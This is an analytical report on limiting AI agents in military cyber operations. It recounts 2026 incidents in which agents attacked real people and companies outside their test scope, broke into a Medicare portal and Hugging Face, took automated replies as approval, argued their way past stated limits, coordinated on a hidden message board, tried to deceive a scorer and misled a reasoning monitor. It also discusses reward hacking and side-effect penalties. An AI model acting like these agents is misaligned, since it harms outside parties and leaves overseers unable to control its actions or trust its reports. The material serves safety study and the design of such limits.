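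Experience with an agent might justify wider limits later. ARCYBER could extend its gradual loosening of guardrails to cover effects, for example by letting an agent choose the level of degradation after it has repeatedly stayed within its set range in tests. But success at holding a server at half capacity would be poor evidence that the agent could judge when to destroy one.

A commander can also let the agent adjust one measure while keeping the others fixed. For the logistics order, the staff could let the agent increase the loss to 70% if the brigade's traffic rises above 900 messages an hour, but keep the 08:00 deadline and the ten-minute limit on hospital messages. The larger loss would make the queue grow faster, so the agent might have to reduce the loss to stay within the hospital limit before it had slowed the brigade much further.

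## How can an intelligence-collection agent be kept from causing disruption?

An agent that only has to copy information should cause none of the effects in the logistics order. Suppose the staff want to know the brigade's delivery schedule before the withdrawal and send an agent to the same server that afternoon. Its tasking reads: *Copy the delivery schedule by 20:00. Do not change how the server, or anything connected to it, works.* This is collection, which means entering a system to obtain information without intending to change how the system works. The GTG-1002 campaign was also collection. A collection agent may still disrupt something, because breaking into a computer always changes it a little and sometimes damages it.

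### Why states separate collection from effects

In the United States, intelligence collection and disruption have different legal foundations. Title 10 of the federal code covers the armed forces and Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence, so officials use "Title 10" and "Title 50" as shorthand for military and intelligence authority. Disrupting an enemy's server is normally a Title 10 operation, while an intelligence agency that copies files from it normally acts under Title 50. Different congressional committees oversee the two. Agencies can usually collect under standing procedures, but disruption often needs approval from very senior officials.

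The difference between collection and disruption also matters in the law of armed conflict. Pouw and Pijpers, writing for the Lieber Institute, classify reconnaissance as an ordinary military operation, so the rules on attacks don't apply to it. If an agent sent to read a schedule disables the server instead, the commander may have carried out an attack without the required assessment of civilian harm.

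The victim can't see which authority an intruder is acting under. In February 2024, US agencies inferred that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, partly because its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage. If the brigade's technicians found the agent in their server, they might expect an attack, disconnect the server and warn their commander, just when the withdrawing force needs the brigade to suspect nothing.

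### The line in Presidential Policy Directive 20

President Barack Obama signed *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, usually known as Presidential Policy Directive 20, in October 2012. It was secret until Edward Snowden leaked it in June 2013. The directive defines a cyber effect as the "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. It defines cyber collection as entering someone else's systems without authorisation, primarily to gather intelligence and "with the intent to remain undetected".

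One definition describes an outcome and the other a purpose, so an operation can meet both. The directive resolves this overlap by treating activities that are "essential and inherent" to collection, such as avoiding detection, as part of collection even if they create cyber effects. An operator who alters a record to hide the intrusion is therefore still collecting, despite having manipulated information.

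Copying that exception into an agent's tasking would be risky. A human operator can ask a lawyer whether a step is essential, but an agent that finds security software blocking its access to the schedule could decide that switching the software off is essential. The exception's wording doesn't clearly rule this out.

The directive did limit collection by requiring the president to approve any cyber operation "reasonably likely" to have significant consequences, including loss of life, serious retaliation or significant damage to property. But the head of the department made that judgment in advance, so an operation could go ahead without the president's approval if the head didn't think a serious failure was likely.

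Preparing access for later use falls between collection and effects. An operator who enters the brigade's server to read the schedule may leave a way back in, which a colleague could use the next day to slow the server. Under the directive, collection covers information for future operations, so studying the server for a later attack counts as collection. But offensive effects operations include those intended to "enable" effects, which seems to cover leaving a way back in. Another US definition, quoted by Pouw and Pijpers, lists gaining access as an offensive action, alongside disrupting and destroying. In 2018 Congress classed properly authorised secret military operations in cyberspace, including "preparation of the environment", as traditional military activity, which kept them outside the stricter rules for covert action but didn't make it easier to tell what an intruder intends.

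Mitchell (2018), in *Mixed views as Trump scraps Obama order on offensive cyber actions*, reported that President Donald Trump had withdrawn the directive that August. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that still treats "cyber surveillance" and "cyber effects" as separate kinds of operation. The memorandum concerns a programme for private companies to act against foreign cybercriminals under government control.

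### Why the line is hard for an agent to keep

The second sentence of the collection tasking is nearly impossible to obey literally. Logging in to a server usually creates a record, and reading a file uses memory and processing time. If the brigade's virtual server shares a physical machine with the hospital's, copying a large archive at full speed could slow the hospital's systems even though the agent has altered nothing. An agent that notices this has to refuse the task or decide for itself which changes don't count.

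The access that lets an agent read a file often lets it change the file too. An agent with administrator rights on the logistics server could copy the schedule at 19:00 or, given a different instruction, halve the server's capacity at 02:00. A planted message or a misread order could therefore cause a collection agent to disrupt a system without any further break-in.

Even a simple network query can make some equipment malfunction. NIST, the US standards agency, gives examples in its guide to securing industrial control systems. In one, staff sent a query to list the devices on a factory network, which froze a system that was making computer chips and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In another, a similar query made a robotic arm move. These staff knew their networks, so an agent in an unfamiliar network should expect similar surprises, particularly near medical or industrial equipment.

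Obstacles create a different problem, because removing one can look like a step towards collecting. Suppose a backup program has locked the delivery schedule. Stopping the backup would free the file, but if the hosting provider runs one backup for all its customers, the hospital would lose that night's copy of its patient records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warned that advanced models can "identify alternative pathways to success" when circumstances change. It also noted that OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off for that test. The ability to find another way is useful in a collection agent, which makes it hard to train out.

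### The Syrian router

Human operators collecting intelligence have also reportedly caused disruption by accident. According to Snowden, an NSA hacking unit tried to install software remotely on a core router at a major Syrian internet provider in 2012, during the country's civil war. The unit wanted to read email and other traffic from much of the country, but the router stopped working completely and Syria lost its connection to the internet. Defense One's *Snowden Says the NSA Shut Down Syria's Internet* (2014) puts the outage at several days. Gizmodo repeats the claim that the hackers rushed to repair the router remotely but couldn't.

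Several outlets carried the story, but all drew on one *WIRED* article, and Snowden told its author only what an intelligence officer had told him. Techdirt's *Syria Dropping Off The Internet In 2012 Was Result Of NSA Hack* (2014) also reports that the internet company Cloudflare, which analysed the outage at the time, pointed to updates in router settings. This is some evidence against the story, because such updates would fit a deliberate shutdown at least as well as a broken router.

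If the account is true, the damage came from the installation, before the NSA had collected anything, so a rule against changing data during collection would not have prevented it. A better rule would forbid an agent to install anything on equipment that many people depend on unless staff have tested the same installation on an identical device. A plan to undo the damage would also have failed, because the operators lost their means of repair along with the router.

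### The Medicare statistics portal

An AI agent assigned only to find information broke into an Australian government server in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

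In a later email to the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created "a small test file" on the server, which it read back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, deleted data or arranged a way to return. The email confirms that the agent wrote at least one file, a point on which the public accounts had differed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the agent had written files to an internal server, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and file names.

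Nobody noticed the intrusion for almost eight weeks. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September. The government's systems had missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

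OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The agent responded to a refusal by looking elsewhere, and it changed a system when it needed only to read. The file was probably a check on whether it could write to the server. The case doesn't show how an agent with a military tasking would behave, since nobody had told this one to break in anywhere or given it the limits that such a tasking would contain.

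The delay in finding the incident matters just as much to a commander. OpenAI had records of what its agent did but took weeks to find the incident, in a review of billions of runs. The company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Its strategy chief told an Australian parliamentary committee that this had allowed OpenAI to report another improper access within 48 hours. An agent ordered to stay silent, as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to, would give its operators little to monitor.

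### Read-only permissions and limits on change

The most direct remedy is to let the agent read but not write. The software that checks the agent's tool calls can block any that would change the target. In the delivery schedule case, the agent would be unable to stop the backup, regardless of its reasoning. It could still read the wrong files, so the staff must also specify which data it may open.

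Such software has to recognise changes, which is harder than it sounds. The Medicare agent created its file through the same public interface that people use to request reports, so a check that classed everything sent through that interface as a request for information would have missed it. Reading in large volumes can also do harm, so the permission needs a maximum read rate.

Gaining access may require changing the target system, as it did in the Syrian account. The staff could therefore separate access from collection. Human operators would get in and install whatever the agent needs, under a separate approval, and the agent would then collect intelligence with read-only permissions. This gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, but it keeps people in control of the most dangerous stage. This separation isn't possible for a tool that must find its own way through an air-gapped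 network.

If the agent must make some changes, the staff can list the ones it may never make, such as deleting data, stopping a program, restarting a machine, locking a user out or switching off a safety system. This is an open-world list, so it may omit a harmful change. Closed-world rules suit collection better because the agent needs to make so few changes. The staff can permit it to create and remove its own temporary files and forbid all other changes. This also replaces the vague "essential and inherent" exception with a rule that software can enforce.

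A limit on the total change an agent can make helps keep harm from building up. The staff might allow the agent two temporary files, one gigabyte of copied data and 2% of the server's processing capacity. If the agent runs several copies of itself, they must share one allowance. Otherwise ten copies could use a fifth of the server's processing capacity. The staff should also reserve part of the allowance for cleaning up, or the agent could reach its limit with its own files still on the server and no permission to remove them.

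Any such limit is imperfect because the size of a change is a poor measure of its importance. A large temporary file may do no harm, while one changed setting in a router could cut off a country. Counting changes therefore works best when a list already rules out the dangerous ones. The count also has to come from records that the agent can't alter. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs for AI cyber operations, along with tests in realistic simulated networks and a way for operators to intervene.

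### Side-effect penalties

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have looked for a more general way to keep an agent from causing unnecessary damage, without anyone having to list the kinds of damage in advance. During training, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes the world more than it needs to.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure damage by the options it removes. A broken vase is a large side effect because nobody can get back to a world with an intact vase. Moving the vase to another table is a small one. Their penalty is:

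Penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

Here c is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline it is compared with, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. R(b, s) is how easily the agent could reach a state s from the baseline, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there, and R(c, s) is the same for the current state. The formula takes the drop from R(b, s) to R(c, s) for each of the N possible states, counting any increase as zero, and averages the results.

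Suppose a router can be working, slow or dead, and that the agent can move it from working or slow to any other state in one step, but can never revive it. If each step reduces R by 10%, the figures are:

| State to reach | From the baseline (working) | From slow | From dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Resulting penalty | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

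The penalty for disabling the router is 19 times the penalty for slowing it, although nobody told the agent that disabling a router is bad. As with any penalty in a reward, other points can outweigh it. If the information is worth one point, an agent that disables the router while obtaining it finishes with 0.37 points, more than it would get by doing nothing. Doubling the penalty lowers the score to −0.27.

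Attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2020) measures an agent's impact using goals instead of states. Engineers give the agent extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, then penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the agent has a reason not to acquire abilities it doesn't need. This seems useful for collection, where an agent may gain access to far more machines than its task requires. But entering the target is also a gain in ability, so a strong penalty would discourage the mission itself.

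Both methods depend on the baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline causes problems. One option is the state of the world when the agent starts, but the agent is then penalized for changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test games, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it, and an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi away. On the logistics server, the brigade's staff may overwrite the delivery schedule during the afternoon. The old version would be permanently lost, so the agent could lower its penalty by blocking the update, which is the kind of disruption the penalty is meant to prevent.

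A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this, but it gives the agent a reason to cancel out the mission's own results. In another of the games, the agent earns points by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break, as it would have without the agent. Under the logistics order, an agent with this baseline might halve the server's capacity as instructed and then help the brigade's ammunition arrive by other means.

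A third choice of baseline, updated at every step, is what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. This gives the agent no reason to undo its results, but also no reason to repair damage, because the baseline already includes past damage. For example, it could leave its temporary files on the server without further penalty. Doing nothing can also cause harm, since an agent that stops halfway through installing software on a router may leave the router broken.

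The evidence for these penalties comes mostly from small games, where researchers can work out each action's effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a more complex game with moving patterns of cells, and reduced side effects. A real network has far too many states to list, and the average in the formula would give the hospital's patient records no more weight than an unused folder. Engineers could train an agent with such penalties in simulated networks and hope it becomes generally careful. In an enemy's network, however, its caution would depend on its predictions. If the agent believed an installation was safe, as the operators in the Syrian account presumably did, it would expect almost no penalty and go ahead.

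## How do agents misread the limits they are given in words?

Software checks and training can narrow what an agent does, but the agent still reads its order as text. In 2026, agents in several cyber tests attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Some testers had left a limit unstated or told the agent something untrue, and better wording could have fixed that. In other runs, the agent considered the limit in its reasoning and crossed it anyway, which is much harder to prevent with words.

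Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The testers had switched off the filters that AI companies use to block misuse, to measure what the models could do. The public versions of the models are therefore less likely to behave this way. But a military intrusion agent would probably run without such filters too, since they would block its work.

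### A boundary nobody stated

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one such exercise in July 2026, with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

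In the prompt, as OpenAI (2026) describes it, AISI told the agents to act as security experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. It identified the simulated networks that were in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. It also gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't explain what else they were allowed to do online. AISI had intended any attack to stay within the simulated networks.

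A human security tester would have understood this without being told. According to AISI, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told either. Mythos 5 had almost certainly seen plenty of text on the law and ethics of security testing, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" from agents with open internet access and no filters. His view is reasonable, but 112 runs under broadly the same conditions passed without an incident.

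AISI later tested how much a stated boundary helps. It built a simulation in which the agent faces a difficult security exercise, earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every tool call, so the agent could not reach a real system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the scope didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after AISI rewrote the scope to rule out the internet more explicitly.

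AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the system card, and gave a higher figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* puts Astra's rate of completed supply-chain attacks at 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed none. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software that other people maintain.

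Neither account explains the gap between 12% and 29.2%. AISI may have changed the scenarios between the two reports, tested another version of the model or concentrated on the cases in which it was most likely to attack. A looser definition of an attack is unlikely to be the reason, since counting only completed attacks should, if anything, lower the figure. In both accounts, Astra attacked far less often, though still occasionally, once the instructions limited it to the listed, local systems.

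The logistics order limits which machines the agent may act on, but not which people. To get access to the brigade's server, an agent could deceive the hosting provider's civilian staff. It could still claim to have obeyed "Act on that server only", since it would have changed nothing on any other system. The staff who wrote the order probably never thought of forbidding this, because they wouldn't expect an operator to try it without asking.

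### An order that contains a false statement

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as severe. In all four cases, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, perhaps because whoever wrote them assumed Claude couldn't reach any others.

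The models therefore kept finding evidence that contradicted their instructions. One of them, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application (Fortune, 2026) before recognising that the company was real and stopping. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

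Mythos 5 kept to the false premise longer. Malicious software it had published ran on 15 real systems while the model kept writing that everything was simulated. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real and reran the model. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more readily that it might harm someone, but it behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

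In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures than to model failures. It has since withdrawn that reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An officer therefore can't count on an agent to correct a false statement in its order once the agent learns the truth, since it may instead use the statement as a reason to continue.

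Suppose the staff write, based on last week's intelligence, that the brigade's server has a physical machine to itself, but the provider has since moved the hospital's systems onto the same machine. An agent that finds patient records there might trust the order over what it sees. Military agents might also mistake real networks for simulated ones, because they train and rehearse in simulations. After a dozen mock hospitals, an agent could assume that a real one is simulated too. The tasking should state that the network is real and tell the agent what to do when what it finds contradicts the order.

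### Lists with gaps and names that match twice

AISI's July prompt contained a list of permitted networks and a list of forbidden systems, so the agents had to work out the status of anything on neither list. Models seem to lean towards treating such things as permitted. OpenAI found that much of its models' misbehaviour in coding work came from "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

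Extra prohibitions can therefore weaken an order. "Act on that server only" already protects the hospital, along with a shop that rents space from the same provider. But because the next sentence of the logistics order singles out the hospital, an agent could infer that the commander cares about no other neighbour and would accept a little harm to the shop. The staff can avoid this by writing that the ban covers every other system, whether or not the order names it.

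A name on a list can also match the wrong thing. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's four cases, correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, which OpenAI described in August, an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Mythos 5 appears to have made a similar mistake in AISI's exercise. In a passage from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, the agent searched the internet for words related to the scenario and found an unrelated project that it seems to have taken for part of the task.

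A "logistics server" could equally belong to a civilian haulage company. The staff should identify the brigade's server by its address and at least one other feature that the agent can check, and tell the agent to act on neither machine if two match the description.

### A goal that seems out of reach

In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without leaving the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive solutions. This explains only part of what happened, because agents in other runs had everything they needed and still left the scope.

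Anthropic has since tested this conflict with a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. In Anthropic's fourth real case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The model might have done no harm if the testers had given it a way to give up.

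The logistics order could produce the same conflict. If the brigade and the hospital share a physical machine, the agent may find that every available way to halve the brigade's capacity also slows the hospital. Most officers would treat "its services must not suffer" as final and report that the task was impossible. But the order doesn't specify that the limit outranks the goal or that failure is acceptable.

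Stating the commander's intent can make these misreadings worse. An agent that knows a whole force is withdrawing across a river tonight has a strong argument for tolerating slower computer systems at a hospital. The commander should still include the intent, but add that an agent can use it to justify doing less than the order permits and never to justify doing more.

### A vague reply taken as permission

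In AISI's September simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated system replied that the model should use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply probably wasn't written by a human. OpenAI reports that Astra asked in 81% of cases and went ahead after only automated messages in 27%. These percentages probably describe runs that AISI selected as more likely to go wrong, because Astra attacked in only 12% of the full set.

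GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested approval. Astra tends to request it, which is an improvement if someone is there to answer. If no one is, the request can make matters worse by creating a record of an approval that nobody gave.

Under mission command, soldiers are used to vague permission such as "use your judgement", which does delegate some authority to a trusted subordinate. Suppose the brigade switches to its standby server and the agent asks whether it may follow. An automatic acknowledgement from headquarters, such as "message received, continue mission", would not grant that permission. Even a tired duty officer who typed "carry on as you think best" might mean only that the agent should continue within its existing limits. The tasking therefore has to define what counts as approval. How headquarters should handle such requests is a separate design problem.

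With these gaps closed, the limits on the agent's actions might read: *Change nothing except the server at the address in the annex. Every other system is off limits, whether or not this order names it. Use the internet only to send reports, and do not contact or deceive anyone else. The network and its users are real. If more than one machine fits the description, or the network differs from the annex, do not begin. Report instead. If you cannot halve the capacity within these limits, leave it as it is. The purpose of the operation does not justify exceeding them. Only a message from the duty officer that names the system, the action and the time can extend this order.*

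That order takes more than a hundred words to replace five, "Act on that server only", and it still doesn't specify which machines the agent may pass through to reach the server. A model can take in all of an order that long, though human readers might skim it, and AISI's 2 runs in 500 suggest that the extra words are worth writing.

### A limit the agent understood

In a subset of AISI's runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, according to OpenAI, and often attacked outside targets anyway. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model justified the attacks by arguing that they were not dangerous or not forbidden. Mythos 5 did something similar in July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought the software platform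 it was using was more likely to be "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

The agents were given the limit, or had enough evidence to infer it, and found an argument for an exception, so "misreading" understates what they did. Models differ in how much evidence it takes for them to drop such an argument. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcript suggesting that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Clearer wording would probably help with a model like that. Mythos 5, however, stopped only when it had near-certain proof that it was attacking real systems.

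In the logistics order, the staff can rule out in advance the argument that "that server" includes the standby machine, but they can't list every other argument a capable model might produce during six hours in an unfamiliar network.

Even at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one breach in 100 missions would be about 33% if each mission carried that risk independently. AISI designed its simulation to tempt the model, so an ordinary mission may carry less risk. But the staff can't know the true figure, which is a good reason to have software outside the model block forbidden actions.

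People who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning may also be misled by its arguments. Anthropic tested one monitoring system on transcripts of its incidents, and the system missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was at risk. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

The main doubt about AISI's September results is that a model may act differently when it suspects it is in a simulation (simulation awareness). Astra often wrote that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly concluded that they don't exist, the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in a real network. Anthropic's follow-up tests have the same weakness, since the newer models took harmful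 actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

This doubt is less comforting in light of the real incidents, where Mythos 5 also wrote, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. An agent that behaves well only towards things it believes are real could harm a real hospital if it mistakes it for a simulated one.

### Whether newer models keep to their limits

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own tests support this claim, but AISI's simulation is evidence against it.

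| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: looked for a way past a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: attacked planted systems outside its target during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: caused unintended outcomes in office tasks, without a policy on when to ask | 18.8% | 3.4% |
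| OpenAI: the same, with that policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| AISI: completed an attack on outsiders in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Greater skill may explain part of the contradiction, because Astra can complete attacks that Sol would fail to finish. But skill can't explain all of it, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often.

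Training is another possible cause. OpenAI developed the test with planted systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It says it did not build training exercises to match the test, but its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned that attacking the machinery of a test is cheating without learning that third-party software is off limits. OpenAI cautions that the zero gives limited evidence about other tasks.

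The flags in coding tasks also call for caution, because OpenAI identified them by judging the model's written reasoning. It reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall from 73 to 34 could reflect reasoning that reveals less. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model found a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking whether it could. A collection agent with a licence to "find the delivery schedule" might likewise use the hospital's passwords without asking.

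A military user would also have to interpret some of these results differently. OpenAI wants its models to stop at an "access denied" error, but an intrusion agent exists to get past the enemy's barriers. It has to ignore "access denied" from the enemy brigade's network while obeying a refusal from its own headquarters, and none of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can tell the two apart. Training a model to bypass barriers in enemy networks could easily make it more likely to violate its commander's limits.

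Newer versions of a model don't necessarily get better at staying within their limits. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, then shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models. The Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured the model's ability rather than whether it obeyed its limits, so an armed force that adopted it could not assume that GPT-6 Astra's scope results applied to the newer model.

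### Tests without a chain of command

Nobody in these tests had the authority to order an attack on an outsider, and the agents had no genuine permission to harm anyone. A military agent would have a lawful order to attack something. That could make it more careful, because a clear order leaves less to guess. It could also make it bolder, because it could treat permission to attack the brigade as permission to attack anything in the way. Opus 4.7 held back when it saw signs that an attack was unauthorised, which suggests a genuine order might remove some of its restraint.

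The agents also took all their instructions from a single prompt. An officer's order comes with ROE from higher headquarters, conditions from a legal adviser and perhaps caveats from an ally, any of which may change during the night. The tests don't show how an agent would act if the brigade commander extended the operation to 09:00 while the ROE still ended it at 08:00, or whether it could tell who had the authority to set the end time.

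Most of the limits in these tests concerned which systems an agent could attack. An agent could respect all of them and still misread "by half", begin the effect twenty minutes early or leave out a report. The agents were also only trying to obtain a flag, a hidden piece of data. None of them had to choose between a hospital's records and the safety of the soldiers it was supposed to protect, so these tests are a poor guide to what a model would do in that situation.

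## What happens when the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing?

An agent that understands a limit and crosses it anyway may be following a habit from its training. During reinforcement learning, a grading program scores the model's attempts at tasks, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

Reward misspecification means scoring an agent on a measure that it can raise while failing to achieve, or even defeating, what its developers wanted. Researchers call the resulting behaviour "reward hacking". The grader often scores only the result. If an agent reaches its goal through a machine it should have left alone, and the grader doesn't detect this, training reinforces both the agent's skill and its use of off-limits machines.

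### What an agent learns from capturing flags

Capture-the-flag exercises are convenient for training because software can easily check whether the agent has the flag. Exercises scored by the number of compromised machines are convenient too, because software can easily count them. Either kind of exercise affects a model if its developer trains the model on it or uses the scores to choose which version to keep.

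Suppose the only route to a flag passes through a machine outside the authorised scope. An agent that recognises this, stops and reports it scores zero, the same as an agent that gives up after a minute. An agent that takes the forbidden route gets full marks if the grader checks only the flag. Over many such tasks, the agent learns to persist, because stopping never earns points. In the logistics order, the right outcome may be to leave the server alone and report that the limits rule out the task. A grader that measured only the server's capacity would record this as a failure.

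OpenAI found examples of this in its own training when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, submitted a copy and was rewarded. Another had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its interface had no setting for this. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such out-of-scope probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the break-in.

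OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary difficult to draw, especially for an intrusion agent.

### What a breach has to cost

Engineers can discourage breaches by subtracting points for them, but the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains. Suppose success is worth 100 points. The direct route to the enemy's server works 30% of the time, and a detour through a civilian machine works 90% of the time. On average, the direct route earns 30 points and the detour 90, so the breach pays unless the penalty exceeds 60. If the grader detects only half the breaches, the penalty must exceed 120, because the agent pays it only half the time. The general rule is:

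Penalty > value of success × gain in the chance of success ÷ share of breaches detected

| Case | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| Grader detects every breach | 60 |
| Grader detects half | 120 |
| Grader detects one in ten | 600 |
| Grader detects half, and the direct route never works | 180 |
| Grader detects half, and success is worth 1,000 points | 1,200 |

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose engineers set it at 1,000 points and detect every breach, but an agent on the direct route has a 3% chance of touching a civilian machine by mistake. That risk lowers the agent's average score by 30 points, which cancels out everything the direct route earns, so the agent has no reason to attempt the mission.

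Rewarding honest reports of failure allows a smaller penalty. If such a report earns 50 points, the direct route earns 65 on average and the detour 95, so if the grader detects every breach, any penalty above 30 makes the direct route the better choice. The agent still has a reason to try, because giving up at once would earn only 50.

All these figures assume that engineers know the odds, which they don't for a network they have never seen. They also assume that the agent can't change how often the grader detects a breach.

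### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a specified software flaw to obtain a flag. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and at least some of these are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try methods outside the rules. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks they discussed on their message board. The agents also found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

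Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' instructions clearly restricted them to the specified flaw. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their scope, but this rarely stopped them. One gave its reason for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it".

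OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that graded them, worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags. But they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

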